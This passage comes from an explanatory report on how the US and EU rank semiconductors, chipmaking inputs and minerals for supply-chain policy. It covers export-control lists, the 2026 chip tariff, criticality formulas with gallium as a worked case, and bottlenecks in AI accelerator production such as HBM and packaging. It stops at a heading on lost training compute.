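# How governments rank semiconductors and AI-related items for supply-chain analysis: criteria for critical and foundational technologies

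## What the ranking is for and what it covers

Governments rank semiconductors and other goods needed for artificial intelligence so they can decide which to study, protect or restrict first. These include finished chips, the machines that etch them, valves inside those machines, chemicals, design software and process engineers' know-how. US export-control law calls all of these "items". A ranking orders items by some measure of importance, and officials use it to decide where to spend their time and apply their legal powers over trade.

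Governments rank these items because they have too few staff to monitor all of them closely. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body of US chipmakers, counts more than 50 types of specialised manufacturing equipment, hundreds of material inputs, and between 1,000 and 1,500 steps to turn silicon into a finished chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency with most of the relevant US powers, had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Its staff also cover aerospace, chemicals and many other sectors. In a letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and a critic of the bureau's leadership, says that BIS processed 30,500 export licences in 2025 and took 62 days on average, against 38 days in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

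The same small agency also investigates imports. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes a bureau struggling to handle tariff investigations and AI chip reviews at once. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS has asked Congress to fund 1,077 positions in fiscal 2027, but the increase heavily favours enforcement, with 290 extra agents and only 38 engineers to help decide licences and testify in court. GAO still lists its advice that Commerce plan its workforce for the long term as open, and the department had no progress to report in May 2026. With staff this limited, an analyst who spends a month mapping the supply of one item is, in practice, leaving others unmapped.

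### The decisions a ranking feeds

The best-known use of the ranking is export control, where a government bans certain sales abroad or requires a licence for them. In early 2026 the US government approved licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an AI accelerator, which is a chip package built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models (Brackett 2026, *Supply chain*). Officials had to judge whether the H200 was valuable enough to China to withhold. They allowed sales under conditions, a decision many in Washington disputed.

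Import tariffs are a fuller example, because the United States recently went from a very long list of items to a very short one. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten to impair national security, once the Commerce Department has investigated. Commerce opened an investigation into semiconductors in April 2025. It covered bare wafers, old and new chips, chipmaking equipment and the components of that equipment, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. The Secretary of Commerce reported to the president in December 2025. The proclamation that followed, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), includes the findings that the United States consumes roughly a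 quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of those it requires, and that all 16 of its critical infrastructure sectors depend on them.

The tariff itself covers much less. The president imposed a 25 per cent duty from 15 January 2026 on what the proclamation describes as "a very narrow category of semiconductors". It applies to three tariff subheadings, and within those only to logic chips inside set bands of performance and memory bandwidth (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Supply Chain Dive names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the main targets. Even these chips are exempt if they are imported for US data centres, research, repairs or several other purposes. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, as a result, almost none of the $143.2 billion of computer processing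 units imported in the first half of 2026 was subject to the duty.

Officials ranked items at some point between the wide investigation and the narrow tariff. The result is public, but the criteria were still unpublished when Cassidy Levy Kent described the case, because Commerce had not released its report. Unusually, the threat identified in the proclamation depends on what the buyer does with the chip. The proclamation treats an accelerator as welcome if it helps to build up the US technology supply chain, but as a danger to national security if the identical chip is imported for another purpose.

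The exemption may not last. The president ordered an update on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026, but Stan reported in late August that nobody had published one. In September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, was still drafting a broader tariff. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that it would spare companies that produce in the United States. Using tariffs to encourage domestic chip production may conflict with the aim of building data centres at home. During the investigation, *Semiconductor Imports and U.S. National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warned that more expensive chips could slow their construction. A trade association whose members include large data-centre operators later estimated that ending the exemption would cost $90 billion a year, but those members have an interest in keeping it.

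Governments also have to choose which items to subsidize within a limited budget. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside about $53 billion to revive US chipmaking and research. CSET's *Supply Chains*, a research page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points to work by Will Hunt on how much of that money should go to each type of chip. For stockpiles, governments must also choose what to buy and store. The US National Defense Stockpile, for instance, holds germanium, a metal used in infrared optics and some chips. Metals are better suited to storage than accelerators, which newer models overtake within a few years.

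Starting in December 2027, a procurement ban that Congress passed in 2022 will stop federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese makers: SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. The least drastic use of a ranking is monitoring. In December 2024 BIS (2024) published a survey of mature-node chips, which are made with older processes, in the supply chains behind US critical infrastructure. BIS used the Defense Production Act to compel companies to answer. BIS's *U.S. Microelectronics Industrial Base Assessment* describes a second survey, which covers the country's whole microelectronics industry, as the CHIPS legislation requires.

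Mistakes do much more harm in some of these uses than in others. A survey of the wrong item wastes some months of staff time and annoys the companies that must fill it in. A mistaken export control can make an exporter lose its market permanently, and foreign competitors may grow by taking over those sales. An office could therefore reasonably use a rough ranking to guide its monitoring but require much better evidence before it restricts a sale.

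### Two security questions

In all of these decisions, governments consider both dependence, meaning what others could withhold from them, and denial, meaning what they could withhold from a rival. The two produce different rankings. CSET's research programme includes both aims: secure access to advanced chips for the United States and a "generational lead over peer competitors".

The same item can rank very differently on dependence and denial. Polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make wafers and solar cells, comes mainly from China (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips*, 2026). For Washington, it therefore ranks high on dependence but near the bottom on denial, since there is no point in refusing China what it already makes in bulk. Advanced chip-design software ranks low on dependence and high on denial. Its leading suppliers operate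 largely from the United States, so American officials worry little about losing access and a good deal about who else has it.

Some items score high on both questions. The United States taxes imports of the H200 chip and also licenses its export to China. American data centres get the chip from factories abroad, and Chinese AI developers would struggle to find its equal at home. The Chinese government was considering the same two questions before the recent controls. Its national policy for reducing dependence, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates to 2014, is to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030.

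Denying items to a rival can also worsen dependence on that rival. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on memory chips and chipmaking equipment for China. The next day China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States, a ban it suspended in November 2025. A ranking of items for denial is therefore incomplete unless it also considers what the rival could withhold in return.

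### One accelerator from software to data centre

The H200 also shows where all these items sit in the supply chain. It begins as a design. Nvidia's engineers specify what the chip must do and lay out its billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which checks the circuit's timing, power use and geometry. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core intellectual property. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, design accounts for most of the industry's research spending and added value. Nvidia does not own a chip factory, so it sends the finished layout to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

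TSMC's factory is full of chipmaking equipment from other firms. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the silicon, deposition machines add thin films, etching machines cut material away, and metrology machines measure the result. Each may contain hundreds of subsystems, including lasers, optics and control chips, so chipmaking equipment also depends on chips. This dependence is one reason a list of critical items tends to grow once analysts start tracing suppliers of suppliers.

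Another set of companies supplies the materials. Polysilicon becomes a large crystal, which a wafer maker slices into thin discs up to 12 inches across. The factory also uses photoresist (a light-sensitive coating), very pure gases, cleaning chemicals and polishing slurries.

In wafer fabrication, the factory builds circuits on those discs layer by layer over a period of months. The industry sorts logic chips by "node", a label in nanometres that once described a physical dimension and now mostly refers to a generation. The association's scheme classes 7 nanometres as advanced and 28 as mature. Each type of chip has its own sequence of steps and its own machines, so a factory cannot easily switch between products, and spare capacity for car chips does not relieve a shortage of accelerators.

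The H200's processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips joined by vertical wires running through the silicon. The stacks sit right beside the processor. Memory companies make HBM on separate production lines from those used for logic chips. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and HBM into one accelerator. For the H200, TSMC mounts both on a slice of silicon with very fine wiring and fixes the assembly to a base that plugs into a circuit board. Brackett describes advanced packaging as a recognised bottleneck for US capabilities. A country without it could fabricate excellent processors and still have to send them abroad to be made into accelerators.

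The last stage is the data centre. Server makers mount several accelerators on a board and add general-purpose processors and networking, and the operator connects thousands of these servers. The largest installations are used for frontier training, the training of the most capable AI models of the day. The servers also contain many mature-node parts, including power chips, analogue-to-digital converters and input-output controllers, and a server will not run if it is missing a power chip that costs a few dollars.

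### How control lists sort these items

Export officials work from the Commerce Control List rather than from a picture of the supply chain. The list is the US catalogue of items with both civilian and military or weapons-related uses. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, whose first digit gives a broad category, such as 3 for electronics. The letter after it gives the kind of item, and the remaining digits identify the entry. The chip entries below come partly from the register of controls in BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*.

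| Letter | Kind of item | Example in electronics |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished goods and components | 3A090: AI accelerators above set performance levels, and HBM |
| B | Production and test equipment | 3B001: chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines |
| C | Materials | 3C001.e: gallium oxide substrates |
| D | Software | 3D006: software for designing chips with the newest transistor structure |
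| E | Technology, meaning know-how | 3E004: methods of slicing, grinding and polishing very flat 300 mm wafers |

An exporter first finds the list entry whose technical description fits the product, then looks up the reasons for control that BIS attaches to that entry, such as national security or anti-terrorism. A country chart shows which of those reasons trigger a licence requirement for the destination. The exporter must also check the buyer and the intended use, because some buyers and uses require a licence whatever the product.

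A product that falls under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but fits no entry on the control list belongs to a default class called EAR99, which includes most ordinary commercial goods. An EAR99 item usually needs no export licence unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company, or is intended for a forbidden use.

Officials wrote the export control list to deny items to others, which limits its use for supply-chain analysis. An item's classification number reflects how much harm it could do in the wrong hands and is a poor guide to how badly its loss would hurt at home. Many of the plain power chips in an AI server, for example, are EAR99, the designation for items that are subject to the export rules but not on the list. Customs officers use a separate system of tariff codes, so the H200 has one number when it leaves the country and a different one when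 it enters. An analyst comparing trade figures with export licences has to match the two by hand, and the categories do not correspond.

### Who does the analysis

Two offices within BIS handle most of this work. BIS's *Office of Technology Evaluation (OTE)* describes the duties of one of them. That office's Data Analytics Division studies export records and licence applications. Its Emerging Technology Division identifies technologies for control under section 1758 of a 2018 export-control law, and assesses their maturity, the US lead and the supply chain. A third division examines foreign availability, which is whether a country under controls can get a comparable item elsewhere in sufficient quality and quantity. If it can, the control achieves little. Committees of industry engineers advise on the technical thresholds.

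The Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security handles import investigations, and the Semiconductor Industry Association addressed its comments in the section 232 case to that office's director. One office therefore tends to focus on denying access to technology and the other on dependence on imports. The two offices are part of BIS, whose head told Congress that its mission covers both "critical technology and supply chains" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review export licence applications, and GAO has had to recommend that BIS give them access to all relevant information on each one.

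Other governments divide the work differently. In the European Union, the European Commission maps the chip supply chain under the European Chips Act of 2023 and maintains the common export-control list, while member states issue the licences. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry both licenses exports and works to secure chip supply at home. In the United Kingdom, the Export Control Joint Unit handles export controls.

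### Three choices in any ranking

A ranking needs a unit, a set of criteria and a way of combining them. The choice of unit matters a good deal, and it differs between US measures. BIS's Entity List, which names foreign companies that US exporters may not freely supply, uses the firm. The January tariff used products within certain performance bands. In August 2026 the White House put a 15 per cent tariff and minimum prices on polysilicon products, making the unit a material. This was part of a wider turn towards raw inputs that Hsiao (2026) observed that month in *From fabs to feedstock*. In the US government's 2026 list of critical and emerging technologies, one of the 14 entries, "semiconductors and microelectronics", covers the whole chain from design software to server.

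A unit that large is too broad for an analyst to act on, while one that is too small hides the dependencies it shares with related items. Twenty chips may each look replaceable even though the same factory makes them all. Brackett similarly argues that broad definitions of the AI supply chain dilute priorities and narrow ones miss risks. Her example is the field-programmable gate array, a chip that its user can reconfigure after purchase. Defence systems rely on it, but policymakers have largely overlooked it while concentrating on the leading graphics processors.

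The criteria depend on the purpose of the ranking. An office assessing its own country's dependence on an item will want to know how much harm losing it would do, how likely the loss is and how long a replacement would take. If the aim is to deny the item to a rival, the office will care more about whether the rival can make it or buy it from someone else. Data such as market shares help answer some of these questions, but data are much less useful for others, such as how likely a blockade is.

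Rankings are hardest to check at the step where separate scores are combined, because the choice of formula is a judgement that can look like arithmetic. The Commerce Department's SCALE tool, which scores supply-chain risk across US industries, must include such a judgement somewhere. Suppose an office scores two items from 1 to 10 for the harm their loss would cause and for the chance of that loss. A lithography machine gets 9 for harm and 1 for chance, and a common power chip gets 5 and 4. Adding the scores puts the machine first, by 10 to 9, but multiplying them puts the chip first, by 20 to 9. Better data on either item would not settle which formula to use, because that depends on how much weight the office gives a small chance of a very large loss compared with a moderate chance of a moderate one.

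## Critical: the harm of losing an item and the chance of losing it

An item is critical if losing it would do serious harm and the loss could plausibly happen. Pure nitrogen meets only the first condition. A chip factory would stop within hours without it, but suppliers separate it from ordinary air, often on the factory's own site, so a foreign government has little power to withhold it. Tellurium, a metal used in some solar cells, meets only the condition of plausible loss. China has restricted its export to the United States, but *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025) puts the expected American loss at almost nothing, because by 2023 the United States exported more tellurium than it imported.

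Criticality combines the harm if supply stops with the probability that it stops, known as supply risk. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss. For example, a 5 per cent chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion. The US Energy Act of 2020 similarly defines critical minerals as those that are essential to economic or national security and have a supply chain "vulnerable to disruptions" from causes such as war, foreign politics or a sudden jump in demand.

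Governments have developed this idea furthest for minerals. Nassar and colleagues, most of them at the US Geological Survey (USGS), ranked 84 minerals and mineral products by expected loss. Their results help distinguish criticality from price, market size, scarcity and technical sophistication.

Price, market size and natural scarcity are poor guides to whether an item is critical. Gold is expensive but ranked last, because if foreign suppliers stopped selling it to the United States, American mines would gain more from the higher price than jewellers and other users would lose. The world used about 20 million tonnes of copper in 2020, but copper misses the European Union's thresholds for a critical material because so many countries produce it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the AI supply chain, notes that gallium has no reported reserves because it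 is found in traces almost everywhere that aluminium ore is. The capacity to refine gallium, however, is rare.

A material's sophistication can also be a misleading guide to how critical it is. Potash, a salt mined for fertiliser, ranks 13th on the USGS team's list because about 90 per cent of US net imports come from Canada. Silicon metal, which includes ultra-pure polysilicon, ranks 82nd despite China's dominance of that market, because the United States exports silicon of a higher grade and value than it imports. The score covers trade in the material itself, not the silicon inside imported solar panels and chips, so it does not settle whether the polysilicon tariff of August 2026 was aimed at a real dependence.

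### The European method: two scores and two thresholds

The EU has put its method into law. Annex II to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1252* (2024), usually called the Critical Raw Materials Act, sets out how officials calculate a score for economic importance (EI) and another for supply risk (SR). Economic importance comes first:

EI = Σ (A × Q) × SI

For each industrial sector, officials multiply A, the share of the material's use that goes to that sector, by Q, the sector's value added as a share of the economy. They then add up the results. SI is a substitution index, which lowers the score if other materials could replace this one at a reasonable cost.

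The sectors are broad. Computers, electronics and optical products form a single sector, and a material used in a small part of it gets credit for the whole sector. The score therefore reflects the size of the industries that use a material more than the output they would lose without it. Grohol and Veeh (2023), in *Study on the Critical Raw Materials for the EU 2023*, the European Commission's last full assessment, report that arsenic became critical when its economic importance rose from 2.6 to 3.0. It rose because value added grew faster in the metals and minerals sectors that use arsenic.

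Supply risk has more parts:

SR = [HHI(world) × IR/2 + HHI(EU) × (1 − IR/2)] × (1 − R) × SI

HHI, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, measures concentration by adding up squared market shares, in this case those of countries. Before adding them up, officials multiply each squared share by a score from 0 to 10 for how badly the country is governed, and adjust it for export taxes, quotas and bans. They do this once for world production and once for the EU's actual sources of supply. IR, or import reliance, is net imports as a share of net imports plus domestic production, and it determines how much weight each result gets. If the EU imports everything, the two results count equally, and if it imports nothing, only the result for its actual sources counts. R is the share of supply that comes from recycling, and the last term is a second substitution index.

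Where there is enough data, officials calculate supply risk separately for mining and for refining and use the higher score. A material is critical if it scores both at least 2.8 for economic importance and at least 1 for supply risk. In 2023 Grohol and Veeh screened 70 materials or groups of materials and proposed 34 for the list. Copper and nickel were among them although they missed the thresholds, because the law automatically adds any material the EU has classed as strategic.

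Because the threshold is sharp, the list is sensitive to small changes in scores and to how the scores are calculated. Helium was critical in 2017, dropped out in 2020 and came back in 2023, when its economic importance rose from 2.6 to 2.9. Indium, used in flat screens, left the list after its supply risk fell from 1.8 to 0.6, mainly because officials had begun to count the EU's own sources as well as world supply.

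### The American method: simulated cut-offs

The USGS team estimates losses in dollars. For the 2025 list it simulated more than 1,200 disruptions, in each of which one country stops all its net exports of one mineral to the United States for a year. The calculation starts with the share of the available supply that disappears:

n = NI / (NI + W)

NI is what the United States normally buys, net, from the country that cuts it off, and W is what the rest of the world produces. Next comes the new price, P′, compared with the old price, P:

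n = (P′/P)^a − (P′/P)^b

The exponents are price elasticities. Exponent *a* describes how much more other producers supply as the price rises, until they run out of spare capacity. Exponent *b*, which is negative, describes how much users cut back. In the simulation of a Russian cut-off of palladium, a metal used in catalytic converters, the price rises by 24 per cent but the available quantity falls by only about 5 per cent, because South Africa has spare capacity.

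The team then feeds the new price and quantity into a table of the US economy that records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A computer searches for the pattern of production closest to the old one that uses no more of the mineral than is still available. The harm is the resulting fall in gross domestic product (GDP), minus what domestic producers of the mineral gain.

Finally, the team multiplies each loss by the probability of that disruption and adds up the results for each mineral. Most of the probabilities come from machine-learning models trained on past trade barriers. For 17 minerals that China had already restricted, the team set the probability of a Chinese cut-off at 100 per cent.

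| Mineral | Rank of 84 | Main scenario | GDP loss if it happens | Probability | Expected loss, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samarium | 1 | China | $4.5 billion | 100% | $4,498 million |
| Rhodium | 2 | South Africa | $64.3 billion | 4% | $2,752 million |
| Gallium | 6 | China | $1.4 billion | 100% | $1,419 million |
| Niobium | 10 | Brazil | $10.4 billion | 4% | $394 million |
| Potash | 13 | Canada | $2.5 billion | 11% | $287 million |
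| Neodymium | 17 | China | $0.4 billion | 40% | $154 million |

The team recommended every mineral with an expected loss above $2 million. It set this threshold by sorting the results into classes with a statistical method and drawing the line between two of them. A mineral below the line could still qualify if it had only one domestic producer, and zirconium was included on that basis. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Geological Survey's Critical Minerals List* adds that caesium, rubidium and scandium were listed on the basis of a qualitative judgement because there were too few data to run the model.

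A ranking by expected loss can place a severe but unlikely disruption below a milder, more likely one. A South African cut-off of rhodium, another catalytic-converter metal, would cost about 14 times as much as the Chinese cut-off of samarium, but rhodium ranks lower because the team thinks that cut-off is unlikely. When the Department of the Interior, which publishes the list, released the draft, it warned that the weighted figures look small beside a $29 trillion economy and that a real disruption would do far more damage. An office deciding what to stockpile should also look at the unweighted column.

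Samarium's first place also depends on an assumption about prices. So little samarium comes from outside China that the equations gave implausibly high prices, and the team had to cap them, based on the price at which an industry using samarium would have no value added left. About half of the loss calculated for samarium comes from users paying more.

### Gallium: the scores and the events

Gallium is a metal that refiners recover as a by-product of aluminium. Its compounds, gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, are used in radio chips, LEDs and efficient power supplies. It passes the EU's threshold for economic importance, and its supply risk is easy to estimate by hand. Grohol and Veeh put China's share at 94 per cent of world supply and 71 per cent of EU supply. Squaring those shares gives 0.88 and 0.50. Because the EU imports nearly all its gallium, the two figures get about equal weight,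 and their average is 0.69.

The missing number is China's governance score, which can be estimated from europium. China produces all the world's refined europium, so europium's concentration term is 1, and its supply risk is 5.6. Recycling and substitutes can only lower a score, so China's governance and trade factor must be at least 5.6. If the same factor applies to gallium, its supply risk is at least 0.69 × 5.6, or about 3.9, before any deduction for substitutes, compared with a threshold of 1. Recycling makes little difference because hardly anyone recovers gallium from old products.

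Those shares are averages for 2016 to 2020, and the position has since worsened. Akimitsu's more recent concentration score for world gallium production is close to 9,800, on a scale where 10,000 means a single producer. This implies that China produces about 99 per cent of the world's gallium.

In the American results, almost all of gallium's expected loss of $1,419 million comes from the Chinese scenario. Industries that use gallium lose $1,231 million by producing less and only $116 million by paying more for the metal, and other industries bear the rest. Nearly all the damage is in semiconductor manufacturing. This fits Akimitsu's argument that the threat from a dominant supplier of a cheap input is the loss of supply, since even a steep price rise hardly changes the cost of the finished product.

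China began requiring export licences for gallium on 1 August 2023. Chinese customs recorded no gallium exports that month, and shipments then resumed at a lower level. Quoted prices in Europe roughly doubled by the end of 2024. China banned gallium sales to the United States outright in December 2024.

Gallium was on the EU's first list in 2011 and on the American list of 2022, so both methods had correctly singled it out well before the restrictions they were meant to anticipate. But listing it did not secure the supply. Germany stopped producing gallium in 2016, and China then became the EU's main supplier.

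The size of the American estimate is much harder to check. The ban lasted about eleven months, close to the year in the simulation, but a loss of $1.4 billion is about 0.005 per cent of US GDP, too small to see in national statistics. The simulation also assumes that no Chinese gallium reaches the United States through other countries. Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that traders were reportedly already getting round the parallel ban on antimony. If they did the same with gallium, American manufacturers would mostly have paid more without running short, and the true loss would be nearer to the $116 million than to the total.

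The team gave gallium a probability of 100 per cent because China's ban was already in force, not as a forecast, and China suspended the ban in the same month that the Interior Department published the final list. If gallium had received the 40 per cent that the team gave to a Chinese cut-off of neodymium, its expected loss would have dropped to about $570 million and its rank to eighth. At 4 per cent, the average across all scenarios, it would have fallen to about $57 million and 28th place. The EU method has a similar limitation, because its data are several years old by the time a list appears. The European Commission stated in 2020 that its assessment does not forecast future trends, and it commissioned a separate foresight study for that purpose.

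Neither method counts the harm to a government that makes concessions under a threat China never carries out. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, points out that China can use the possibility of a cut-off to seek concessions on trade, technology or security long before any crisis.

### From minerals to chips and machines

A study for the European Parliament suggested extending the EU method from raw materials to product groups and sectors. This would be difficult for semiconductors, partly because of problems with the trade data.

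Customs codes are already too coarse for some minerals. Grohol and Veeh gave titanium in general, most of which becomes white pigment, a supply-risk score of 0.5, but titanium metal, which aircraft makers need, scored 1.6. Purity can matter as much as the substance. Neon scored only 0.7, but the lasers in many lithography machines need a very pure grade of it. Two Ukrainian companies that made about half the world's supply of that grade stopped work when Russia invaded in 2022.

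Trade codes are less precise for chips. The January 2026 tariff defines the AI accelerators it covers by performance and memory bandwidth, which ordinary trade statistics do not record. The industry data are no more detailed, since the American model treats all semiconductor manufacturing as one of its 402 industries. Nassar and colleagues can separate the part of an industry that uses a mineral from the rest, but they rely mainly on sales data from 2017 to 2021, before the boom in AI accelerators.

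Companies know much more about their own suppliers than any customs office does. They are reluctant to publish this information, according to NNCTA's *Cross-Cutting Lessons from the Five Pilot Areas*, a report by a network of US researchers who tested ways of assessing critical technologies. The network found that most data on production are private, unlike data on scientific research. Firms may be willing to share supplier data with a neutral third party, which could then find weak points that no single company can see. Otherwise, governments can require firms to provide the data, as BIS did in its survey of mature-node chips.

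Chips also change faster than governments update their lists. EU law requires a five-year average of trade data, which is reasonable for gallium because the element doesn't change. For AI accelerators, a five-year average would mix several generations, including older ones no longer worth protecting. The EU must review its list by May 2027 and at least every three years after that. According to USGS's *Interior Department releases final 2025 List of Critical Minerals*, the US list will be updated at least every two years, which is about the life of one accelerator generation. An office could avoid some of this problem by ranking functions that outlast individual products, such as advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory, and naming current products only when it needs to act.

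Both methods have a deeper problem with items made by very few firms, because they treat countries as the suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The EU formula multiplies a country's share by its governance score. Because the Netherlands is well governed, a country outside the EU that used the formula would give these machines a fairly low supply risk, but a fire at ASML or one of its sole suppliers would still stop deliveries. Grohol and Veeh acknowledge a milder form of this problem with nickel, where their scores leave out who owns the mines and refineries.

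The American equations fail in a different way, when one country is the only producer. If that country cuts off supply, n is 100 per cent, no other producer can step in, and the calculated price is infinite. Nassar and colleagues found no such case among minerals, but lithography would be one. Their probabilities would not apply to semiconductors either, because they depend on a long record of trade barriers, and there is no comparable record for a blockade of Taiwan. Canada's probability for potash, for example, is 11 per cent partly because Canada restricted mineral exports in eight years between 1989 and 2023.

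A factory must keep replacing the gallium it uses, but it can run a lithography machine for many years. If deliveries of new machines stopped, existing chip output would continue and only expansion would suffer. Losing spare parts and maintenance engineers would reduce output much sooner. An analyst would therefore have to score the machine, its parts and its servicing separately, and specify how long the interruption lasts.

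GDP is a poor measure of military harm. Newer military radars use gallium nitride chips, but the American model estimates that a gallium disruption would cause roughly no loss to the industry that makes detection and navigation instruments. The model does estimate a loss to the guided missile industry from a samarium disruption, but it counts the value of the missiles not built and leaves out the effect of lacking them in a war. Nassar and colleagues state that they did not factor in security consequences beyond the economic ones and left those to consultation between departments. The final list does depart from their model. USGS's *About the 2025 List of Critical Minerals* includes arsenic, which the team had recommended removing, and describes it as used in semiconductors.

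### If almost everything is critical

One objection to these criteria is that almost anything can count as critical, which makes the label little use for setting priorities. Every item in a supply chain is there for a reason, so an imaginative analyst can describe a disaster that would follow from losing it. Producers have an incentive to encourage such claims, since a place on the list can bring subsidies or protection. The lists give the objection some support. The EU's grew from 14 materials in 2011 to 34 in 2023, although officials also screened more candidates. The USGS team recommended 72 of the 84 minerals and mineral products it examined, or six in seven, including 12 that qualified only because another form of the same mineral did.

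The ranking by expected loss is more useful than the "critical" label. Samarium's expected loss is more than a thousand times that of europium, yet both are officially critical. Nassar and colleagues suggest that policymakers with a different tolerance for risk could move the cut-off. At $2 million, 59 of the 84 minerals qualify on their own expected loss. At $22 million, 43 qualify, and at just over $200 million, 13 do. An office with the staff to study a dozen supply chains could choose the dozen minerals with the highest expected loss without having to define "critical".

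Such a ranking depends only on relative losses, so doubling every loss would leave the order unchanged. Errors that affect some items more than others can change the order, and the probabilities contain many such errors. Nassar and colleagues tested this with potash by cutting the probability of losing Canadian supply to a tenth. The expected loss fell from $287 million to about $41 million, still some 20 times the threshold, but that would move potash from 13th place to 35th. For chips, where the probabilities would be rougher still, an office could be fairly confident about which items belong on a long watch list but much less confident about which ten to study first.

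## Critical to training frontier AI models

Analysts could choose the first ten items by asking which items limit frontier training. American chip controls aim to protect a lead in AI, and GDP barely reflects whether the United States keeps or loses that lead. But almost any part of an accelerator is loosely "critical to frontier training", so the phrase needs a measurable test.

An analyst could estimate how much computing power for training (compute) would be lost if the item became unavailable, then multiply that by how long the shortfall would last. A shortfall of 1 million accelerators for six months and a shortfall of 500,000 for a year both come to 500,000 accelerator-years. Because accelerators differ greatly in speed, the analyst would first convert them into a common unit, such as H200 equivalents.

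How critical an input is also depends on the size of the disruption. Nobody could build an H200 without HBM, photoresist, packaging or any of dozens of other inputs, so they are all equally critical if the loss is total. But most real disruptions are partial, such as a fire at one of several factories, and a partial loss of one input can do far more damage than an equal loss of another.

### The scarcest input sets the output

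A given accelerator design needs set amounts of processor, memory and packaging, much as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. Extra frames are no help to a bicycle maker who has run out of wheels. Economists call this a fixed-proportions model:

Output = min(L/l, H/h, P/p)

L, H and P are a year's supply of logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging, and the lowercase letters are the amounts of each that one accelerator uses. Dividing each supply by the amount used per accelerator gives the number of accelerators that input allows. The input with the smallest number is the binding constraint, because the industry can't build more accelerators than that.

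Suppose there are enough logic wafers for 10 million accelerators, enough HBM for 8 million and enough packaging for 12 million. HBM then limits output to 8 million. Losing a tenth of the HBM would cut output by a tenth, to 7.2 million. Losing a tenth of the packaging would not change output, because enough would remain for 10.8 million accelerators.

If memory makers then expand to supply enough HBM for 13 million accelerators, output rises only to 10 million, because logic wafers are now the limiting input. The table shows how much output falls if a tenth or half of each input is lost, before and after that expansion.

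| Input lost | Before: 10% loss | Before: 50% loss | After: 10% loss | After: 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 0% | 37.5% | 10% | 50% |
| HBM | 10% | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Packaging | 0% | 25% | 0% | 40% |

HBM drops from first place to last, although the accelerator needs as much memory as before. Spare capacity protects only against small losses, so an office worried about a blockade should use the columns for a 50 per cent loss, and one worried about factory fires should use those for a 10 per cent loss. The model can also help governments decide what to subsidise. Before the expansion, 10 per cent more HBM would yield 800,000 extra accelerators, while 10 per cent more packaging would yield none.

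The actual constraint has shifted in a similar way. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) were then using nearly all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its form of advanced packaging. TSMC expanded that capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. The packaging shortage eased, and HBM became the bottleneck during 2025. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to tighten next, as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. An office that kept its January 2025 ranking would have continued to prioritise packaging after HBM became the bottleneck.

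### Finding the binding constraint

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a way to find which input is holding back accelerator production. A count of finished accelerators alone does not show this, because two designs can use very different amounts of memory and packaging. The researchers estimate how many chips of each type the four designers sold, mostly from company revenue. They multiply those numbers by the wafer area, memory and packaging that each type uses, then compare the totals with world supply. They also adjust for timing, since a factory makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and TSMC packages it about eight weeks before shipment.

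Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four designers used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. The rest of the logic went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. If a tenth of advanced logic production disappeared, accelerator designers could outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers and perhaps lose nothing. They could do little of this for HBM because they already buy almost all of it. The L in the formula should therefore be the amount of logic that accelerator designers could buy in an emergency, which is much larger than the amount they use now.

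The 90 per cent figure for HBM is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks. Epoch AI had no direct measure of HBM capacity, so it used an estimate of the market's value from Micron, which makes HBM. AI designers would buy nearly all the HBM sold even during a glut, because hardly anyone else wants it. The stronger evidence is that the manufacturers have sold out.

Epoch AI's data also exclude everything outside the chip package, such as networking equipment and the other parts of a server. In principle, the formula should include each of these, along with electricity and even the cheap power chips made on older processes. An analyst can leave out an input only after checking that its supply would support many more accelerators than the supply of the scarcest input would.

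### From lost accelerators to lost training

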